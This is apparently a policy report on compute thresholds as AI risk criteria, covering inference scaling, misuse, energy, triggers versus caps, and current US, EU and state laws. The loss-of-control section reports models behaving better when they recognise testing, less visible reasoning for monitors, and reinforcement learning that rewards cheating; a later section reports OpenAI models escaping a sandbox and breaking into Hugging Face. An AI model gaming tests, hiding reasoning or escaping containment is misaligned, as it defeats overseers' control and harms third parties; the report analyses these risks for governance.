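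AISI also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. With the larger budget, the trend in cyber capability over the past year was about 60% steeper, so studies that test models with small token budgets may underestimate both capability and its growth.

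Adding inference to the training total would not fix this. A model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, excluding attention, so the 50 million tokens that turn a 2-hour capability into a 14-hour one take 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Training the example model from the previous section took 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 900,000 times as much. Even if attention multiplied the compute for the long attempt by ten, the addition would be far too small to matter for any compute threshold.

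Extra tokens don't always improve performance. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, which is a reason not to rank models on any single number.

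### Distillation, specialised models and tools

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's answers, weakens the link between training compute and capability. The small model will usually be weaker than the larger one but stronger than a model of its own size trained from scratch. The EU's rules for counting training compute include the compute used to generate the answers, if the company keeps them private, but exclude the compute used to train the larger model. The small model's compute total can therefore understate its capability.

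Comparing models by training compute does not work for specialised models. A model trained only on protein or DNA sequences might help someone design a harmful virus, but training it can take a small fraction of the compute used for a large language model, so it would fall below a threshold set for general models. Executive Order 14110 therefore set a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler agree that some low-compute models could be dangerous and leave their regulation partly to other laws.

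Tools can make a model more dangerous without further training. A language model that can only produce text might describe a weakness in a company's network. With a command line, stored passwords and permission to run for a week, the same model might break into the network, even though its training compute is unchanged.

### Misuse

Compute is a reasonable guide to which general-purpose models will first give criminals or hostile states a new ability. The institute's cyber results fit the assumption that the most capable models are also the most useful to attackers. But the amount of misuse depends on how people access the model. A developer can watch for suspicious requests and block accounts if customers use the model through its own service. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, though the training compute is the same.

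Compute is a much worse guide to who will have the ability later. If the ability first appears at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the fifteen-month calculation implies that developers with a tenth of the compute will have it fairly soon. There will be more of these developers, and a fixed threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP will miss them all. By then, defenders may have fixed the weaknesses that the first models could exploit, so the ability may be less harmful. Heim and Koessler include society's capacity to withstand attacks, which training compute cannot measure, among the reasons to adjust a threshold.

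### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' limits and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The potential damage grows with the system's capability, so training compute gives some indication of how severe it could be. The limited evidence on whether compute also indicates how likely a model is to misbehave is mixed.

Kaplan published scores for misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, from automated tests of four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. The scores improve as the underlying pre-trained model gets larger, a result Kaplan calls preliminary. Four models from one company are a small sample, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because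 it was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives human and automated monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

How a developer divides compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning may affect risk more than the total does. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If one of them mistakenly rewards cheating, intensive training will reinforce the cheating. Kaplan therefore worries that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. On this view, two models each trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could carry quite different risks.

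### Discrimination

Training compute is close to useless as an indicator of discrimination. A program that ranks job applicants might be trained on a few thousand past decisions with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, one ten-billionth of the AI Act's threshold, and still reject women more often because the company's managers did so in the past. An auditor has to compare rejection rates among equally qualified men and women to find the problem.

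Making a model larger does not reliably fix bias. Developers usually report loss as an average over a large body of text, which can fall while errors remain common for a small group, such as speakers of a regional dialect. Bias does have one indirect connection with scale, because if thousands of employers build their recruitment tools on the same popular model, a bias in that model can exclude the same people from jobs at all of them. The number of employers would measure that risk more directly than the model's training compute.

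### Energy use

Training compute can indicate energy use without any inference about a model's capabilities, but the training total is incomplete because it leaves out experiments. Anthropic's statement suggests that frontier developers can keep single runs below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP while devoting substantial resources to experiments.

Running a model after release can soon take more compute than training it did. If the model with 200 billion active parameters processed a trillion tokens a day for its customers, it would perform about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations daily and pass its training total of 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 45 days. The same number of operations can also use different amounts of electricity, because chips draw power while they wait for data and some data centres need more cooling than others. A meter at the data centre includes this extra electricity in its reading, so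 an organisation that can read one has little reason to estimate its energy use from FLOP.

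## Can a compute threshold serve as a risk criterion?

Training compute works well as a trigger for examining a model more closely. It adds little as a rating factor once a developer has tested what the model can do. It is hardest to defend as an acceptance criterion, although some researchers want a worldwide cap on compute because they think nobody can yet measure the danger directly. Harm from energy use needs separate treatment because every operation contributes to it.

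### Compute as a trigger

Developers can estimate training compute from the plan for a run, so a company or regulator can use that estimate to choose which models to evaluate. An evaluation would provide far more information about each model than its training compute does.

How crude this filter can be depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a review costs r, a dangerous model would cause harm worth L, and a review of such a model has a probability e of preventing the harm. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, a review is worthwhile when

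p × e × L > r

In a hypothetical case where a review costs €2 million and has a 50% chance of preventing a €1 billion harm, the break-even value of p is 0.4%. Reviews would therefore pay for themselves even if only one in 250 of the selected models were dangerous.

Suppose developers train 100 models in a year, five of which are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 30 models for review and catches four of the five. The 26 needless reviews cost €52 million, while reviewing the missed model could have been expected to prevent €500 million in harm. A lower threshold that selects 60 models and catches all five would be worth the extra €60 million. If reviewing the fifth model were expected to prevent less than €60 million in harm, the lower threshold would cost more than it saved.

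Needless reviews also take up evaluators' time. If the same staff had to examine 60 models instead of 30, and their chance of preventing harm from each dangerous model fell from 50% to 30%, they would prevent less harm in total despite seeing every dangerous model. The European Commission's small evaluation unit faces this constraint.

Some precautions also have to start before there is a model to test. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, calls for strong protection against theft of the weights before a company develops a model with certain dangerous abilities. The company therefore has to forecast the model's abilities, and planned compute is one of the few figures it has at that stage. *Training Compute Thresholds* accepts precautions based on compute alone, provided that developers can drop them if they later prove unnecessary.

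A second trigger can catch some of the models that a compute threshold misses. For example, a company could review any model that exceeds either a compute threshold or a certain number of users. Reviewing only models that exceed both would mean fewer reviews, but it would miss a small model with 50 million users. Missing a dangerous model usually does much more harm than an unnecessary review, so a first filter normally works better if exceeding either threshold triggers a review.

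### Compute as a rating factor

The independent researcher who wrote to NIST in 2022 wanted compute to count as one measure of a model's misuse risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that this risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society can defend itself. Compute provides no information about those people or defences, so it can improve a misuse rating only by improving the estimate of what the model can do.

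If the rating already includes capability tests, adding compute can count capability twice. Suppose two models do equally well on tests of hacking ability, but the second took ten times as much compute to train. A scheme that scored both test results and compute would rate the second model as riskier, although an attacker would get about the same help from either.

In terms of probability, if compute affects misuse only through capability, then

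P(misuse | capability, compute) = P(misuse | capability)

Evaluators who fully knew a model's capabilities would learn nothing more about misuse from the compute figure. In practice, their knowledge is never complete because tests can miss abilities, so compute still has a smaller but legitimate use.

Suppose that 20% of very large models and 2% of smaller ones have a certain dangerous ability. Testers find it in 80% of the models that have it and never report it by mistake. If q is the share of models of that size with the ability, the probability that a model has it despite a clean test is

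0.2q ÷ (0.2q + 1 − q)

This is about 4.8% for a very large model and 0.4% for a smaller one, so the same clean result is much less reassuring for the large model. If the tests found the ability 99% of the time, the probabilities would fall to about 0.25% and 0.02%, and the difference would matter much less.

It would be better to use compute to decide how thoroughly to test a model, or how much to allow for abilities the tests miss, than to add it to a risk score. Before any tests, compute can also support a provisional rating, which evaluators replace when results arrive. The 2022 proposal is reasonable in that limited form.

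A compute threshold would help buyers less. A hospital could not use it to choose between three chat services built on the same language model, because the compute figure would be the same for all three.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that judges might also treat compute as one indicator of whether harm was foreseeable, even where no law sets a threshold. A developer that had trained one of the largest models would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to expect the model to have powerful abilities. The court would still need evidence about the particular harm.

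### The argument against deciding by compute

Koessler and colleagues argue that compute is too far removed from risk to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk, so a decision based on compute would be subject to both errors.

One approach would start from a limit on the risk itself. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing €1 billion of damage by more than 0.1 percentage points. Its staff would map how the model could contribute to such an attack and estimate how capable it would have to be to exceed the limit. That level would become a capability threshold. The company could proceed if the model tested below the threshold or if adequate safeguards were in place.

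Koessler and colleagues do not recommend relying on the risk limit alone, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable and companies subject to a limit have a reason to produce low ones. Companies can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. But Koessler and colleagues criticise developers for basing capability thresholds on whether an ability could cause great harm, without considering how likely that harm is. Harm may be unlikely because criminals have no access to the model or defenders are prepared, and a compute limit would not account for these facts either.

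Safeguards also do not change a model's training compute. In a joinery, a quieter cutter or better ear defenders can bring a worker's noise exposure below the legal limit. An AI developer can vet its customers, filter dangerous requests and keep the weights private, but none of these measures helps a model meet a compute limit. The only risk treatment that does is a smaller training run, which may still produce a dangerous model if training methods have improved.

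### The case for a hard cap

Supporters of caps mostly accept that compute is a proxy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. They write in their notes that they would prefer to limit capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

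Scher and colleagues worry that a developer could cross a dangerous level of capability by accident and be unable to undo it. Even if the model stayed under control, other people might steal it, and its owner would be under pressure to use it because it was so expensive. On this view, a test after training may come too late, so governments have to decide before training, using something they can measure. A number also leaves less room for dispute than a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities". As an example, they cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

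Under the draft treaty, training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Developers could not use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to further train models that existed before the treaty. The treaty body could make exceptions for safe uses, such as medical technology. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and nearly two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, the level at which the ban starts.

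Proposals for a cap differ on where to set it. Another proposal would limit training to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times higher than Scher and colleagues' limit, and would also limit the speed at which models run to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. Its author set the training limit above the training compute of any model that existed at the time. Scher and colleagues chose a level below which they expect models to be safe with current algorithms, and set it below the training compute of some existing models to leave a margin for better algorithms.

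A fixed cap allows more capable models each year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as estimated earlier, an ability that requires 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when the treaty takes effect would fit within the cap about 15 months later. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many known improvements in AI methods researchers could still have discovered under various caps, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and lets the treaty body change the thresholds.

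Mistakes also cost more under a cap than under a trigger. A needless review costs €2 million in the earlier example, while a needless ban costs the model's entire value. If that value were €200 million, a ban would be justified only if the chance of €1 billion in harm exceeded 20%, which is 50 times the break-even chance for a review. Scher and colleagues would reply that they are concerned about human extinction, so even a small probability is enough to justify a ban. The disagreement is mainly about how likely such a catastrophe is and whether testing would give enough warning.

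Whether compute is a suitable risk criterion depends on the decision it governs. When a company is deciding whether to release a model, testers can examine the model itself, so deciding by compute would ignore better evidence. The case for using compute is stronger when the company is deciding whether to start training, because there is no model to test yet. Even then, the company can pause training at intervals to test the unfinished model, which is a reasonable alternative to a compute cap unless the danger could appear suddenly or the tests could miss it.

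A cap also does little if only one organisation adopts it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A hard cap is therefore a measure for governments to adopt together. A single company could instead require board approval for any training run above a certain size, but this would be a trigger rather than a cap, because the board could still approve the run.

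### Current practice

The EU's Code of Practice uses compute to help decide when to test a model, but not to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The July 2025 text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to describe and justify the trigger points for their light tests. The trigger points can also depend on inference compute, the number of people with access or the tools available to the model. Worrying results lead to a deeper assessment, and every model needs a full assessment before it goes on the market.

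Signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable using capability tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one higher than the model has reached. They also apply a safety margin to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, safeguards that people get around, and improvements after the assessment. They choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but must justify it to the AI Office.

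A signatory could add compute to a tier as an extra metric, but could not define the tier by compute alone. The code allows other kinds of acceptance criteria only where tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four it specifies: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A signatory could try to use a compute limit for a different risk, but would have to explain how the limit kept that risk acceptable.

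The METR template illustrates a capability tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time on hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model to customers, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities and monitor for criminal use.

Even this tier, like any capability criterion, needs to state how much inference compute testers must use. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, a larger token budget raised the length of tasks that the best models could reliably complete from about two hours to 14. If the institute's tasks are comparable to METR's, a company could place the same model on either side of the eight-hour line by changing the token budget.

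Developers, including Anthropic, have used growth in effective compute to decide when a model needs a new evaluation. In an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective compute helped determine when to assess a model. The policy provided for a preliminary assessment, then a comprehensive one, then a decision about the model's capabilities rather than its compute.

Anthropic has since reorganised the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, and a substantially changed version followed on 24 February 2026. The main chapters of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, cover recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, governance and "Risk Reports", some of which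 outside experts review. The notes on the old safety levels are now in an appendix. The earlier policy is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic times its evaluations today.

### An effective-compute trigger at work

Suppose a developer's last fully evaluated model used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and its next will use 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The developer's training methods have become three times as efficient in the meantime, and its policy requires a full evaluation after a fourfold increase.

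| Measure | Last evaluated model | Next model | Growth | Full evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.5 times | No |
| Effective compute, in terms of the old methods | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.5 times | Yes |

With the old methods, the developer would have needed 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a comparable model. A trigger based on raw compute would miss most of the improvement.

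The answer depends on the threefold estimate, which is much less certain than the compute count. The trigger applies if the gain is more than about 2.7-fold, so an engineer who estimated 2.6 would conclude that no evaluation was needed. Engineers can estimate the gain by training small models with both sets of methods and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss, but this can miss improvements that work best at large scale. In the earlier mixture-of-experts example, using the small-scale gain of 1.1 instead of the large-scale gain of four would put growth at 1.65 times instead of six.

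The developer also has to compare each new model with the last one it fully evaluated, not the last one it trained. Otherwise it could double effective compute three times, an eightfold increase, without reaching the fourfold trigger.

A time limit between full evaluations provides some protection against poor estimates. If better methods raise efficiency sixfold a year, effective compute would grow fourfold in a little over nine months, even with no increase in raw compute. Developers often increase raw compute as well, so a sensible limit would be six months at most.

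### A criterion for a risk policy

A developer could adopt the following criterion. The numbers and dates are illustrative, and a developer with riskier models or less reliable tests should choose a lower trigger.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | This criterion determines when we fully evaluate a general-purpose model for misuse and loss of control. It does not determine whether we may release the model. |
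| Trigger | We start a full evaluation when planned effective compute reaches four times that of the last fully evaluated model, when six months have passed since that evaluation, or when a light test shows an unexpected dangerous ability. |
| Calculation | We count pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of training data. We estimate a range for efficiency gains and use the upper end. |
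| Owner | The head of model evaluation, who reports to the board's risk committee and not to the product team. |
| Action | The owner informs the committee within five working days. The security team protects the weights before training starts. The evaluation team reports its results before any release, including release to our own staff. |
| Acceptance | The committee permits release only if the model is below our capability tiers, with a safety margin, or if tested safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. |
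| Discretion | The owner may order an evaluation below the trigger. Nobody may waive one above it. |
| Legal thresholds | The legal team tracks raw training compute separately under each law's counting rules. |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or within 30 days of a serious incident or of finding a dangerous ability in a model below the trigger. |

The row on discretion addresses the risk that staff may treat a model just below the trigger as safe, which is a common weakness of numerical criteria. The review date matters because a dangerous model below the trigger would be direct evidence that it was set too high. If several full evaluations prompted by the trigger found nothing new, the committee could consider raising it, after checking that the tests were demanding enough.

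In NIST's framework, the trigger would fit under GOVERN 1.3 and the acceptance rule under MEASURE 2.6. A company that only buys AI services would need a different trigger, since it may not know how much compute the supplier used. The company could test again whenever the supplier changes the model or gives it access to new tools.

### Energy use

A compute threshold can be more useful for energy, because each operation uses electricity through a known physical process. The estimate should use raw compute. At an illustrative rate of 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per joule, the 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model would take about 16.7 gigawatt-hours before cooling. Using its effective compute of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> would triple the estimate by counting operations the chips never performed.

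An organisation could set an acceptance criterion of, say, 12 gigawatt-hours, which the planned run would exceed. Chips twice as efficient would cut the total to about 8.3 gigawatt-hours, so the developer could meet the limit without training a smaller model. A limit in FLOP would not reflect that improvement, so the criterion should be in gigawatt-hours, or in tonnes of carbon dioxide if the concern is emissions.

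Compute is still useful for forecasting a run's electricity use, which nobody can measure before the run starts. Once the run is under way, measured use should replace the forecast. Scoring a project on both compute and electricity would count the same harm twice.

The energy criterion also needs a separate owner, probably the head of data centres. A model could pass it and still need a full evaluation for misuse, so neither result should offset the other in a combined score.

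## How were the thresholds chosen, and which models do they cover?

Lawmakers based the best-known compute thresholds on the largest models of the time, not on an estimate of how much compute makes a model dangerous. The US government set its threshold above every model then known, and the EU set its threshold just below the leading ones. Most later laws copied the US threshold, often adding a condition about the developer's size.

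### The American and European figures

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This threshold applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, which it never finished doing. The order included no explanation for the number. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that autumn, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly a fifth of the threshold, so the requirement could only apply to future models.

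The order counted both pre-training and post-training compute toward its threshold, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains. The first model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in Epoch AI's dataset is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order. No model known to exceed the threshold was therefore released while the order was in force, although companies had to report training runs that were planned or under way.

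EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed the order. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American threshold as a benchmark for the negotiators. They set theirs ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission explained in its Q&A on the Act that this threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well enough.

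That is a good reason to examine the leading models, but it doesn't justify choosing 10<sup>25</sup> in particular. Any threshold between the training compute of GPT-4 and that of the next-largest model would have had the same effect in 2023. The tenfold gap between the two thresholds is also weak evidence of how dangerous each government thought AI was, because the US wanted early notice of the next generation of models, while the EU wanted duties for models already on sale.

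The US government used the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold again in January 2025, in an export rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of models above that threshold to many countries, unless they had already published the weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

### State laws and South Korea

California's legislature first combined compute with cost in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

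SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the 10<sup>26</sup> figure but replaces the training-cost test with a revenue test that applies only to some duties. Every developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and assess catastrophic risks.

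New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. An earlier version required 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in compute, and had a second tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million. CSIS attributes that tier to concern about DeepSeek-R1, and notes that it would have missed small, powerful models made without distillation. Legislators removed the tier, and the final text uses the same compute and revenue figures as SB 53, as does a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630.

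AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois is the third state with such a law. Its SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but requires developers to have outsiders evaluate their models, which the other two leave optional. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, sets its thresholds only in dollars. It would apply to a developer that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on all its models over the past 12 months.

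South Korea also uses 10<sup>26</sup>, in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act.

| Rule | Figure (FLOP) | Companion criteria | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup>; 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10<sup>26</sup> | Unpublished weights | Export licence | Withdrawal announced in May 2025 |
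| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | None, but the Commission can designate models below the figure | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | Enforced since August 2026 |
| California SB 53, basic duties | 10<sup>26</sup> | None | Report on each new model, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53, heavier duties | 10<sup>26</sup> | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework and assessment of catastrophic risk as well | In force since January 2026 |
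| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted; applies from January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Advanced technology and potential for serious harm | Risk assessment and mitigation | In force since January 2026 |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | 10<sup>25</sup> | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Outside audits, disclosure, government power to block a release | Proposal |

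None of these thresholds is an acceptance criterion for training or selling a model, though the American export rule would have required developers to get permission before sending the weights abroad.

### How many models each threshold covers

According to CSIS, Epoch AI's public list in May 2026 had three models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. The European threshold therefore covered about six times as many listed models as the Californian one.

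These are minimum figures, because the list includes only models whose compute outsiders can estimate. They also show how few companies a revenue condition has to distinguish between. CSIS found that only two developers, xAI and OpenAI, had built the three largest models, and it expected both to meet California's revenue condition.

Forecasters had expected much larger numbers. Kumar and Manning (2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) projected how much compute developers would devote to training in each year up to 2028. They divided that compute among models of different sizes in proportions taken from past data, then counted the models above each threshold. By the end of 2028 they expected between 103 and 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10<sup>26</sup>, with a median of 81. They also expected each year to add more models than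 the year before.

The number of models that will have duties under the AI Act may differ from 165. Some of the 165 may never go on sale in the EU, some may be too specialised to count as general-purpose, and the Commission may add others by designation.

For its forecast, Epoch AI first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment in chips, computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumed that the sizes of other models, relative to the largest, would be distributed much as they had been since 2010, and sampled models from that distribution. In its median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and the largest cluster of chips costs $200 billion by 2030.

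| Epoch AI's scenario | Notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The scenarios depend partly on judgement. Epoch AI lowered its investment figures for the median and aggressive cases after finding that its first versions implied unreasonable electricity demand in 2030. The two forecasts still agree fairly well. If the number of models above 10<sup>26</sup> grew steadily between Epoch AI's median figures for 2027 and 2030, there would be about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

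Both forecasts look too high so far. The three models known in May 2026 are well short of even the conservative figure for the start of 2027. Some of the shortfall is because developers now publish less about their training. But the forecasts also assumed that leading developers would keep making their training runs much larger. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is evidence that at least one leading developer did not need to.

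If that pattern is common, the laws with a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold cover fewer of the best models than their drafters probably expected. A company with one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but its other models could be nearly as capable and fall outside the duties that apply to each frontier model, such as the report on release.

### Thresholds relative to the largest run

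A law could instead cover every model trained with more than, say, a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date:

threshold = 0.1 × compute of the largest run so far

Kumar and Manning expect a threshold of this kind to catch 14 to 16 models a year. The number stays nearly level because the threshold rises with the largest run. Suppose the largest run uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today and grows at Epoch AI's median rate of 4.6-fold a year. After three years, the largest run would use about 9.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and the relative threshold would have risen from 10<sup>25</sup> to 9.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A fixed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would by then be nearly a thousand times smaller than the largest run, at a level of compute that many more developers can afford.

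Only a few developers train models with nearly as much compute as the largest run. In Epoch AI's data, a median of three notable models a year used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. If the trend continues, that number would reach 11 in 2030, compared with 235 models above a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The comparison makes relative thresholds look slightly more selective than they are, because the counts for fixed thresholds are cumulative while those for relative thresholds are annual. Fourteen to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 totals 56 to 64, which is far below 165 but closer to Kumar and Manning's median of 81 for 10<sup>26</sup>. The difference is larger if the law stops covering models once the threshold rises above them, since a regulator would then supervise only the most recent ones.

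Letting models drop out is also the main weakness, because a model is no less dangerous once others have overtaken it. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has the same weakness. One exceptional training run could even exempt every other developer from the law. If the record were 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and another developer then used 6 × 10<sup>27</sup>, the threshold would rise to 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the previous record holder would no longer be covered.

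Under a relative threshold, developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals had used for training before they could work out their own duties. A regulator could collect these totals in confidence and publish the resulting threshold once a year. A relative threshold would suit a law meant to give officials an early look at new models, but a law meant to keep dangerous abilities under supervision would also need a fixed criterion.

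### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains.

The incident fell outside the law for two reasons unrelated to compute. The law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. It also expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, a test of the models' hacking ability. A lower compute threshold would not have changed this. OpenAI already has a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on Epoch AI's list, and its revenue is in the billions.

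Even a reportable incident might not have become public. Developers have 15 days to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but this notice does not go to the victims or the press. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have disclosed such escapes, and KQED points out that others may have had them without disclosing them.

The EU defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. Its definition includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which CSIS says signatories of the Code of Practice must report within five days. A break-in at another company fits the EU definition much better than California's, although lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers models being tested internally. Whether a regulator learns of such incidents depends far more on how the law defines an incident than on where it sets the compute threshold.

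### The dispute over a federal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>

Anthropic has proposed criteria for a US federal law and changed them within a year. In July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, the company suggested covering developers with $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would instead cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

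The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's reason for the compute threshold is to concentrate the duties on models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says the threshold covers a small number of models. According to the framework, however, dangerous models may eventually need less compute, and a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

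On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Most of the criticism came from people who thought the bill was too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have needed to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and could have blocked one only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

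In a post on X quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked whether 10<sup>25</sup> was still the frontier. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for legislation in a public letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argues that the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the 10<sup>27</sup> operations he associates with leading models, and that compliance costs would weigh more on small firms than on rich laboratories, which could gain a competitive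 advantage.

Anthropic's public answer to the leak hardly addressed this point. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino uses "risk thresholds" to mean the amounts of harm that would justify blocking a model, and he says these came from California law. The closest thing to a reply came before Sacks's post, when Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting a threshold that included $500 million in annual revenue.

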